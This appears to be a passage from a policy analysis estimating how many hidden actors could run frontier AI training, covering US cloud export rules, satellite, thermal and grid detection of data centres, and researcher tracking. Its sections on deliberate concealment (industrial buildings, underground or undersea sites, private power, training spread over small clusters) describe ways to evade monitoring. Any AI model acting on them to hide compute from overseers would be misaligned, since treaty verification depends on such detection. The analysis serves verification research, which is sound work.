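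The Bureau of Industry and Security has now narrowed the gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems are exempt.

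According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip capacity, and the capacity of linked data centres is added together. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), analysing an earlier rule, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the new threshold is about 760 H100s. That many would take six years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any useful frontier run, if the data centre recognises the customer as Chinese.

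Two narrower measures also apply. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen their remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever the chips are.

A general duty to identify cloud customers is still only a proposal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify customers and report certain large AI training runs (Simpson Thacher, 2024). In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for the department to implement it. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

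Congress is considering two bills on cloud computing. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January. It would bring cloud access under export controls, including access to data centres in the United States. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. The milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

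These rules target China, so they do little to help find a secret renter from India, the Gulf or Europe. The November rule is also tied to exports, so it probably doesn't cover chips that an American company buys and rents out in the US. Licence applications should give US officials a better list of large Chinese renters by spring 2027, but the public may never see it.

### How many secret renters there could be

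A rented run can count as secret even though the provider knows about it, as long as the public does not. This secrecy is weaker than that of a run on privately owned chips, because the provider's staff can talk, a court can demand the records, and US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. An analyst inside a government with such access should leave out the runs that government already knows about, and so may count fewer than an outsider would.

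The ceiling of 350 runs is a poor guide to the likely number. Most of the large customers found so far are known developers, so they do not add to the number of actors. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad goes to companies nobody associates with frontier training. Those 100,000 H100e would be enough for two or three programmes at 10^26 FLOP, including experiments, if the companies pooled the chips efficiently enough. INF Tech makes such a programme believable, although it was only a third of the necessary size and a newspaper still discovered it.

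Allowing for a few more renters from other countries, a reasonable estimate for late 2026 is zero to five unknown actors renting enough computing power for a 10^26 FLOP training run. At 10^27 FLOP, the most likely number is zero. A customer would need 170,000 H100s, equal to a fifth of CoreWeave's total computing power at the end of 2025, and would pay about $800 million for the final run alone. Very few providers could supply that much, and they would have strong reason to find out who was paying.

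## Finding and measuring data centres

However an actor gets its chips, it has to house them in a building with plenty of electricity and cooling. Analysts can measure such a building fairly well from outside if they know where it is. Finding one that nobody has mentioned is much harder, and a count of secret programmes depends mostly on finding these buildings.

### Measuring a known site

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory in a satellite image. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the ground outside, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Rows of backup diesel generators stand beside the building. There is also normally a substation nearby to convert high-voltage grid electricity for use on the site.

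The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise each feature. Generators look like thin rectangles at regular intervals, without the fans of a cooling unit. American substations are open grey lots full of metal frames and transformers, but those in hot, dry countries may be indoors. A building of the right size with nothing around it except lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Most of this work needs images with pixels no larger than 50 centimetres, and the small fans on some cooling units are clear only when pixels are smaller than 30 centimetres.

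Cooling equipment also indicates how big the site is, because its capacity has to match the heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst can measure all of these from above and then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

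facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from things other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI's default values are 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The estimate of power needed per run used the same values to allow for cooling and losses.

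One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute. The prediction is therefore less than 1% too low.

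The building's IT power must be somewhat lower than its cooling capacity. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts. However, the permit shows only how much heat the towers can remove, which would be the same if the building were half empty.

The Omaha example also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's predictions were nearly perfect in both. For other sites, it compared the predictions with less direct figures, such as power estimated from the number of chips. The predictions were 77% to 118% of those figures, but Epoch AI had used the same figures to tune the model, so the model would probably do worse on new sites. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

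Suppose the model's estimate is 25 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 17,000 H100s. The true figure would usually be between 18 and 35 megawatts, enough for 12,000 to 24,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 70 to 140 days. An analyst can therefore distinguish a site suited to a 10^26 FLOP run from one suited to a 10^27 FLOP run, but cannot say much about how quickly the owner could complete a run there.

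More evidence narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's facility power, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The model fails badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might not have noticed one that only doubled the estimate.

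The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. But one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, which may be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer equipment uses more power in the same space.

#### From power to chips

A site's computing capacity also depends on which chips it contains. When nobody has disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes they are the kinds the owner was buying about three months earlier. This method requires identifying the owner, whom the analyst would not know in the case of a secret programme.

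How much computing power a site gets from each megawatt depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts for the whole Omaha site, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. An unidentified site with 25 megawatts of IT power could therefore contain 21,000 H100e if it used Google's chips but only 12,000 if it used Huawei's.

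Less efficient chips also make a programme easier to find. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, an actor would need about 36 megawatts of IT power with the Ascend chips at Horinger, compared with 20 megawatts with Google's chips at Omaha. The gap may be growing. Epoch AI expects a further building at Horinger to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts in 2028, or 3.6 kilowatts each. These ratios depend on how full the buildings are and on whether Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly. If they are roughly right, a Chinese programme that cannot get foreign chips has to build a bigger site, with more cooling equipment to photograph.

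Horinger is large by Chinese standards but has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

#### Signs that a site is running

Installed equipment may not be in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI checked satellite images for the coloured streaks that moving cooling fans leave. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above the towers of one building but none above those of another, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. Builders had cleared land for three zones in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later. One of the three zones never got enough cooling for AI chips.

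Images can also reveal errors in a company's account. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

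The earliest picture in that series, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards on the site. Khazna did not announce the project until October, and before then anyone looking at the yards would have had little reason to suspect a data centre.

### Searching for unknown sites

Analysts usually need more than satellite images to discover a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists considers images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then uses images to find the exact spot. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It has also found sites by chance, coming across Amazon and Microsoft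 sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of that computing power, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because both the computing power at the listed sites and the world total are estimates.

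Most of the missing half is probably not secret. The database largely leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the database misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Analysts may also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Many of the chips missing from the database are therefore already included in the ownership count under Google, Microsoft and other named companies, so analysts should not add the missing chips to the resource ceiling.

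The 46% figure is also not the chance that Epoch AI would have listed a secret site, because its database consists mainly of places that somebody announced or reported, and a secret programme would try to avoid both. That chance depends on the site's size too. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs a site of about 30 megawatts, well below the level at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy, whereas a run of 10^27 needs about 300. The absence of an unexplained 300-megawatt site from the database is therefore some evidence that there isn't one in the United States, where coverage is best, but the absence of an unexplained 30-megawatt site is very little evidence.

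#### The 10-megawatt limit

A computer can search far more satellite images than a person can. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in these images as data centres or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

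This is the main evidence for the common claim that satellites can find any data centre above 10 megawatts, and it is weak. The classifier missed every site below 10 megawatts, but the largest of these was only 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10. The classifier found every larger site, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were, which affects how much this result proves. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in eight would still have about a 7% chance of finding them all. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

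There is a good physical reason for a limit in roughly this region, though. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how a site's appearance and electricity use change as it shrinks:

| Size of site | What it looks like from above | What its electricity use resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, about 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers on a fairly small building | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses |
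| 1,000 H100e, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100e, about 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Any of millions of mid-size businesses |

Cooling towers are the best clue for finding a data centre in a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100e fits into 2,000 square metres, so an array of towers is unusual on a building that small. Large towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a data centre with a tenth as many H100e would not have them.

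Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, which leaves no power for cooling. The whole site uses 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, so 10 megawatts is enough for 5,000 to 6,000 chips. They would need ten or eleven months to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a patient actor could barely stay below the 10-megawatt limit. An actor in a hurry couldn't yet. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a run that needs a 30-megawatt site today will need less than 10 megawatts in two and a half years.

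Searchers can miss construction even at data centres above the limit. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, first reported in *The Weekly Vulcan Report* that no clearing was visible at a planned 40-megawatt data centre in Scotland, although it already knew about the project and its location. SynMax later reviewed its images and found that builders had cleared the land in January 2026 and put up the first structures in June. The site covered much less ground than most data centres of that capacity, so the early work fell below SynMax's detection threshold.

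#### False alarms

A classifier for finding secret data centres must also rarely flag other buildings, because there are so many of them. Suppose it examines 100,000 large buildings, five of which are secret data centres. It recognises all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so a flagged building has about a 0.5% chance of being a secret data centre. At the same rate, a search of all 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 59,000 false alarms.

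If a second test also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to ten, alongside the five real sites. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap. A hospital with a big chiller plant also uses a lot of electricity all night, so both tests could wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the second test flagged half of the first test's false alarms, 500 would remain.

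A government could feasibly check a thousand candidates. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a sharper picture of each candidate would cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars. Analysts could use an ordinary map to rule out the hospitals and factories.

Most of the remaining sites would be data centres with lawful, ordinary purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70% confidence, and the estimate probably leaves out many in China. A perfect classifier would find all of these, but its results would not show which of them, if any, was training a frontier model, or for whom. Epoch AI often cannot find out who uses even the sites it has studied closely, because the contracts are secret. An actor could therefore run a secret programme in a publicly visible data centre,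 as long as the site looked like an ordinary commercial one.

A data centre is easiest to find while it is being built. Construction disturbs a wide area for a year or more, whereas a finished site changes little. Free satellite images with 10-metre pixels are taken often enough to follow the work. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of equipment the building will hold. An actor that moved into an existing building would avoid much of this exposure, although it would still need to add cooling and a power supply.

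### Heat

Thermal cameras can show whether a data centre is running by measuring how warm its surfaces are. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building at a site called Vineland, with a reported start date of October 2025. The thermal images showed that the cooling units across the roof were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. An ordinary photograph might have suggested that it was in use, because the units were already installed.

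Drones are of little use over a hostile country because they need permission to fly near a site, or at least nobody to stop them. Satellites can photograph a site without permission. In December 2025 the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) published a satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which shows heat from the cooling systems and substations at 3.5-metre resolution. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes to photograph a site up to 20 times a day with a future group of satellites.

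SatVu's choice of subject also shows a limit of thermal imaging, since a bitcoin mine and an AI data centre both turn electricity into heat around the clock. The company also proposes to monitor steel and cement plants with the same cameras. Thermal images are therefore useful for checking a suspicious building, but searching with them would produce many false alarms. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and neither has published how often it identifies unknown data centres.

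### Electricity

Most businesses use much less electricity at night. A training run keeps its chips busy all the time, so the site's consumption stays high and almost constant. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes this with the load factor, which is average consumption divided by peak consumption. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1.

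Parshall counted how many ordinary buildings have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month, among those that use at least 50 kilowatts on average. The count was 6 out of 796 in a collection of real meter readings, and about 7 or 8 out of 492,000 in a simulation designed to represent American commercial buildings. If the first rate held for all 492,000, an inspector would face about 3,700 false alarms instead of about eight. The real readings are not a representative sample, and simulated buildings may be less varied than real ones, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

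The look-alikes are a more serious problem among large electricity users. Metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines all run continuously. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A mine of average size could power about 40,000 H100s, more than twice what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. A utility can easily see that a customer is using 30 megawatts day and night, but it can't tell from the amount alone whether the customer is training an AI model.

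Finer measurements of power use might reveal AI training. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a detector that looks for this rhythm in a facility's meter readings. They tested it on synthetic data from a model of how data centres draw power. The detector's false-alarm rate is reliable only if real facilities behave like the model, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Some operators also smooth out their power use to protect the grid, which would weaken the signal even if they weren't trying to hide training.

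#### Who has the records

Utilities hold customers' meter readings, which outside researchers normally cannot get. Parshall notes that around 85% of commercial meters in the United States record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes, often enough to calculate a load factor. Utilities also monitor roughly 200,000 feeders, the local lines that leave a substation. American courts give businesses less protection than homes against searches of this kind, so the government could probably obtain much of the data.

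Grid records could help the US government find a private programme at home, but would do little to help it find a Chinese state programme. Another country's utilities would have to cooperate, which is unlikely if their own government is running the programme. Parshall's conclusions also apply only where inspectors can trust the readings.

Utilities have found hidden electricity users much smaller than a data centre. Sacramento's municipal utility listed customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average and gave the lists to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the theft took place at around 4,000 sites at its peak. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount billed to customers and eventually cut the theft by more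 than 80%.

BC Hydro could look for missing electricity because the growers weren't paying for it. That method would miss a secret programme that paid its bill, so the utility would have to become suspicious of a paying customer, as Sacramento's did. A 30-megawatt load in an industrial district also stands out less than a growers' house that uses several times as much power as its neighbours.

### Deliberate concealment

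The discussion so far assumes that the operator makes no special effort to hide. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 17,000 H100s, which is near the bottom of the range. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 170,000, which is above the range unless the actor divides the chips among several sites.

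*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several places to hide a data centre and finds that an ordinary industrial building is the easiest to use, because the deliveries and staff look normal and there is little unusual construction. The building hides the data centre from satellites better than it hides the electricity use, since the chips add a constant load to whatever the factory used before.

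Parshall estimates how many American sites could absorb the electrical load of a secret training run without an obvious jump in consumption. A run of 10^27 FLOP over two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Around fifty industrial sites are big enough, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and regulators and statisticians already document these sites closely. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would draw about 3 megawatts, which fewer than a thousand sites could absorb.

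Parshall has in mind a treaty that has slowed AI progress, and two years is a reasonable period in that case. At today's pace, by the same calculation, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. To finish 10^26 FLOP in that time, an actor would need about 11,000 H100s and 17 megawatts, and far fewer factories could add that much load unnoticed.

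Underground sites hide the building and much of the cooling equipment, but the builders have to remove a lot of rock or earth, and the heat must still come out somewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other structures. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but only from close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion and not for searching a country.

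Even a data centre with 100,000 H100e could in principle be built on the sea floor, though an actor that could build on land would probably do so. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that an underwater data centre would be hard to detect once in place but very conspicuous beforehand. Few factories can make the pressure vessels, and anyone can track the ships that lay power cables. Repairs might also reveal the data centre.

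An actor that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any scale. It is also becoming normal for commercial data centres, so it no longer looks suspicious in itself. A government could also use naval reactors, some of which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a site with 100,000 H100s.

Power plants leave traces too, however. Gas turbines need a fuel supply and have exhaust stacks that are visible from above. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 turbines, more than twice the 15 the company had been offered permits for. xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained. Large factories in the United States that generate their own power have to report each month how much they generate, so using some of it for hidden chips would leave a discrepancy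 in their figures.

### Training spread over many sites

An actor could also avoid having a large site by using distributed training across several smaller ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange updates only occasionally instead of after every step, which allows much slower connections between them. Satellites are almost useless for finding these sites, because each can be far below 10 megawatts. Nobody has trained a frontier-scale model this way, so estimates of how well it would work come from simulations based on smaller experiments.

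The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a treaty under which states would register every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. That load would stand out on a household's electricity meter but not on a large business's.

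An actor would need about 130 such clusters to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two years. Parshall counts roughly 235,000 business sites in the United States that could hide one. If inspectors visited these sites at random, each visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. After 5,300 visits, or about 2,650 a year, the chance of having missed all 130 would fall to 5%. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a program of this size would be feasible.

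Inspectors need to find only one cluster, so a bigger programme is easier to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many visits. No government carries out such inspections today, so the calculation estimates what a treaty could achieve and gives no reason to think that anyone would have noticed a dispersed programme by now.

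A secret training programme spread across many sites is most likely to be exposed by the people who work on it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of sites, and that at least one of the technicians who visited them would talk. That number depends on a cap on the memory of each unregistered cluster, which MIRI added to its proposed treaty. Every site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the cap forces an evader to use many more sites.

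Parshall's figures support this argument at 10^27 FLOP, where the memory limit raises the number of 16-chip clusters from about 1,300 to almost 34,000. At 10^26 FLOP, it raises the number only from about 130 to 300. Each cluster would need a technician roughly once a year, so one or two people could maintain 130 of them. Even then, the owner of every building would have to agree to keep the secret or fail to notice the extra equipment, and so would the electricians and internet providers who connected it.

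## Tracking the people who could do it

A secret programme needs people who know how to train a large model. Most of them had earlier careers that left behind papers, online profiles and former colleagues. An analyst can use these traces to judge who could staff a frontier run, and may sometimes notice that a group of such people has disappeared from public view.

### How many people a run needs

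Developers often name a model's contributors in its technical report, and Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) did the same for DeepSeek's papers.

| Model | Everyone listed | Inner group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 712 core contributors |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 222 core contributors |
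| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 85 core contributors |
| DeepSeek V3 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |

Each company decides for itself who counts as "core", so the 712 and the 18 don't measure the same thing. R1 was built on V3, so its 18 core contributors did not have to repeat the pretraining. The GPT-4 list leaves out the Microsoft staff who ran the cluster. But the lists also include people a secret programme could manage without. The V3 list includes 17 people who worked in business and compliance and another 30 who labelled data.

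DeepSeek's figures are probably the closest to a minimum, but V3 was a fairly small run. It used 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of 10^26. A run thirty times larger does not need thirty times the staff. GPT-4 took about six times as much computation as V3, and OpenAI listed 85 core contributors.

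Repeating a training run takes far fewer people than doing it the first time. Fedotkin (2025) reports in *OpenAI engineers* that OpenAI staff thought five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch, although hundreds had worked on the original. Those five to ten would have OpenAI's software, data and working clusters, so a newcomer would probably need more people.

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable guess is 50 to 150 technical staff if the programme develops its own training recipe, and 15 to 50 if it copies one. Neither range includes the people who build and maintain the data centre. A programme that rents its chips doesn't have to hire them.

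### Following careers

An analyst can also use the contributor lists to decide whom to watch. The lists for GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and DeepSeek's seven main papers contain about 2,400 names, few enough for a small team to check once a year. A dozen of these people joining an employer with no known AI project would deserve a closer look, especially if between them they knew how to pretrain models, prepare data and run large clusters.

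Analysts can follow researchers through OpenAlex, a free catalogue that records the institution each author gives on each paper. They use LinkedIn and personal websites to follow people who no longer publish. Company documents and official statements help with senior figures. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey that used such sources to trace the careers of Chinese AI leaders. One of them, Wang Zhongyuan, heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and used to work for Microsoft Research Asia and Facebook.

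Patents name the inventors and the owner, but patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, by which time a training run may be over. Job advertisements appear sooner, and an employer that wants engineers with experience of thousands of connected chips is planning a large project, even if the advertisement does not describe it. A careful secret programme would file no patents and recruit privately, so both sources are more useful for finding hidden capacity at known companies than for finding such a programme.

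Common names cause many errors. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex to reconstruct the careers of DeepSeek's authors, and some of the results look wrong. Their data places one of DeepSeek's main researchers at Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies, and another at Hoshi University, a Japanese pharmacy school. The American institutions on their list include Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre. A few of these links may be real, but OpenAlex has more likely merged the records of AI engineers with those of medical researchers of the same name.

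Other people leave no usable record. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update of the study found known affiliations for only 271 of 356 DeepSeek authors, so almost a quarter were untraceable even though the company publishes its researchers' names. Academic reputation is a poor substitute for affiliation records. Half of the 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1 model had 338 citations or fewer, and many academics who have never trained a large model have more.

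People also learn on the job. A good programmer or physicist who has worked through one large training run can help lead the next without ever appearing on a watch list. Tracking careers can therefore reveal programmes that hire experienced staff, but it will usually miss those that train their own.

### Reading silence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that there was a secret bomb project because related papers had stopped appearing. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, but no American physicist responded to this important result. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the physicist Herbert York's view that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

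After the German invasion Flyorov joined the air force, but he kept looking for new work on uranium whenever he had time. According to the biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the research secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

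Flyorov was right, and he had good grounds. He worked in nuclear fission, which was a small field, so he knew which papers ought to have been appearing. The whole subject had also gone silent at once, which ordinary career changes could not explain. But he could not tell from the silence how big the American project was, where it was or how far it had got.

It also persuaded few people by itself. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British bomb project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Flyorov failed to convince either his colleagues or government officials. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though a senior science official later recalled that Flyorov's letters were one of the main reasons for the Soviet decision.

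In the same museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that Moscow already had better evidence. In October 1941, a spy had supplied a British report on whether a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including some about German work.

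When researchers stop publishing, the reason is harder to interpret in AI because there are so many innocent ones. The leading companies keep their best methods secret anyway, and academics who join them tend to publish less. Suppose 10% of a university group of 40 researchers stop publishing in a normal year. If 15 stopped in one year instead of the expected four, it would be very unlikely to be chance. But a start-up might have hired them, so the analyst would still have to find out where they went. If the 15 came from 15 different universities, the change would go unnoticed.

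#### Travel restrictions

A government that restricts researchers' travel reveals whom it considers important. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies now needed official approval to go abroad. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the controls began at DeepSeek, and companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

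Travel restrictions on AI researchers would be a useful clue if they applied to an institute with no known frontier project. So far, the companies named are all well known. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) explains that China has also held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years. A new restriction on a government laboratory therefore might not stand out.

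The restrictions also deprive outsiders of information. Peierls recalled that in 1945 many Western officers and politicians expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb. Many scientists knew better because they had met their Soviet colleagues, but such meetings had become almost impossible after 1937.

### Where the experienced people are

The number of possible secret actors would be small if only a few countries had enough trained people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tested one part of this by following 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. They were among the 675 people who wrote a random sample of 175 papers accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three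 had gone elsewhere. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%.

The ten people who moved to Chinese institutions came from a sample of only an eighth of the conference's papers. All the papers together might have yielded about 80, or somewhat fewer because some authors wrote several papers. That would be enough for the technical team of one 10^26 run, if they all had the right skills and worked together. A few experienced people can also train many others. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and it is now one of China's leading developers.

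China can also staff a training run without anyone who has worked abroad. In the Hoover Institution's update, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The true share may be higher, because a false match with a foreign hospital would count a researcher as having worked abroad. Of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, ten had purely Chinese careers. An analyst who watched only for researchers returning from the United States would miss most of the people available to a Chinese programme.

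The update also found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This doesn't contradict the finding that 87% stayed in the United States, because the two studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and looked at who left. The Hoover study started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, so it excluded almost everyone who had stayed in America to work for Google or OpenAI. Its 70.3% figure describes DeepSeek's researchers well but is very weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers go home.

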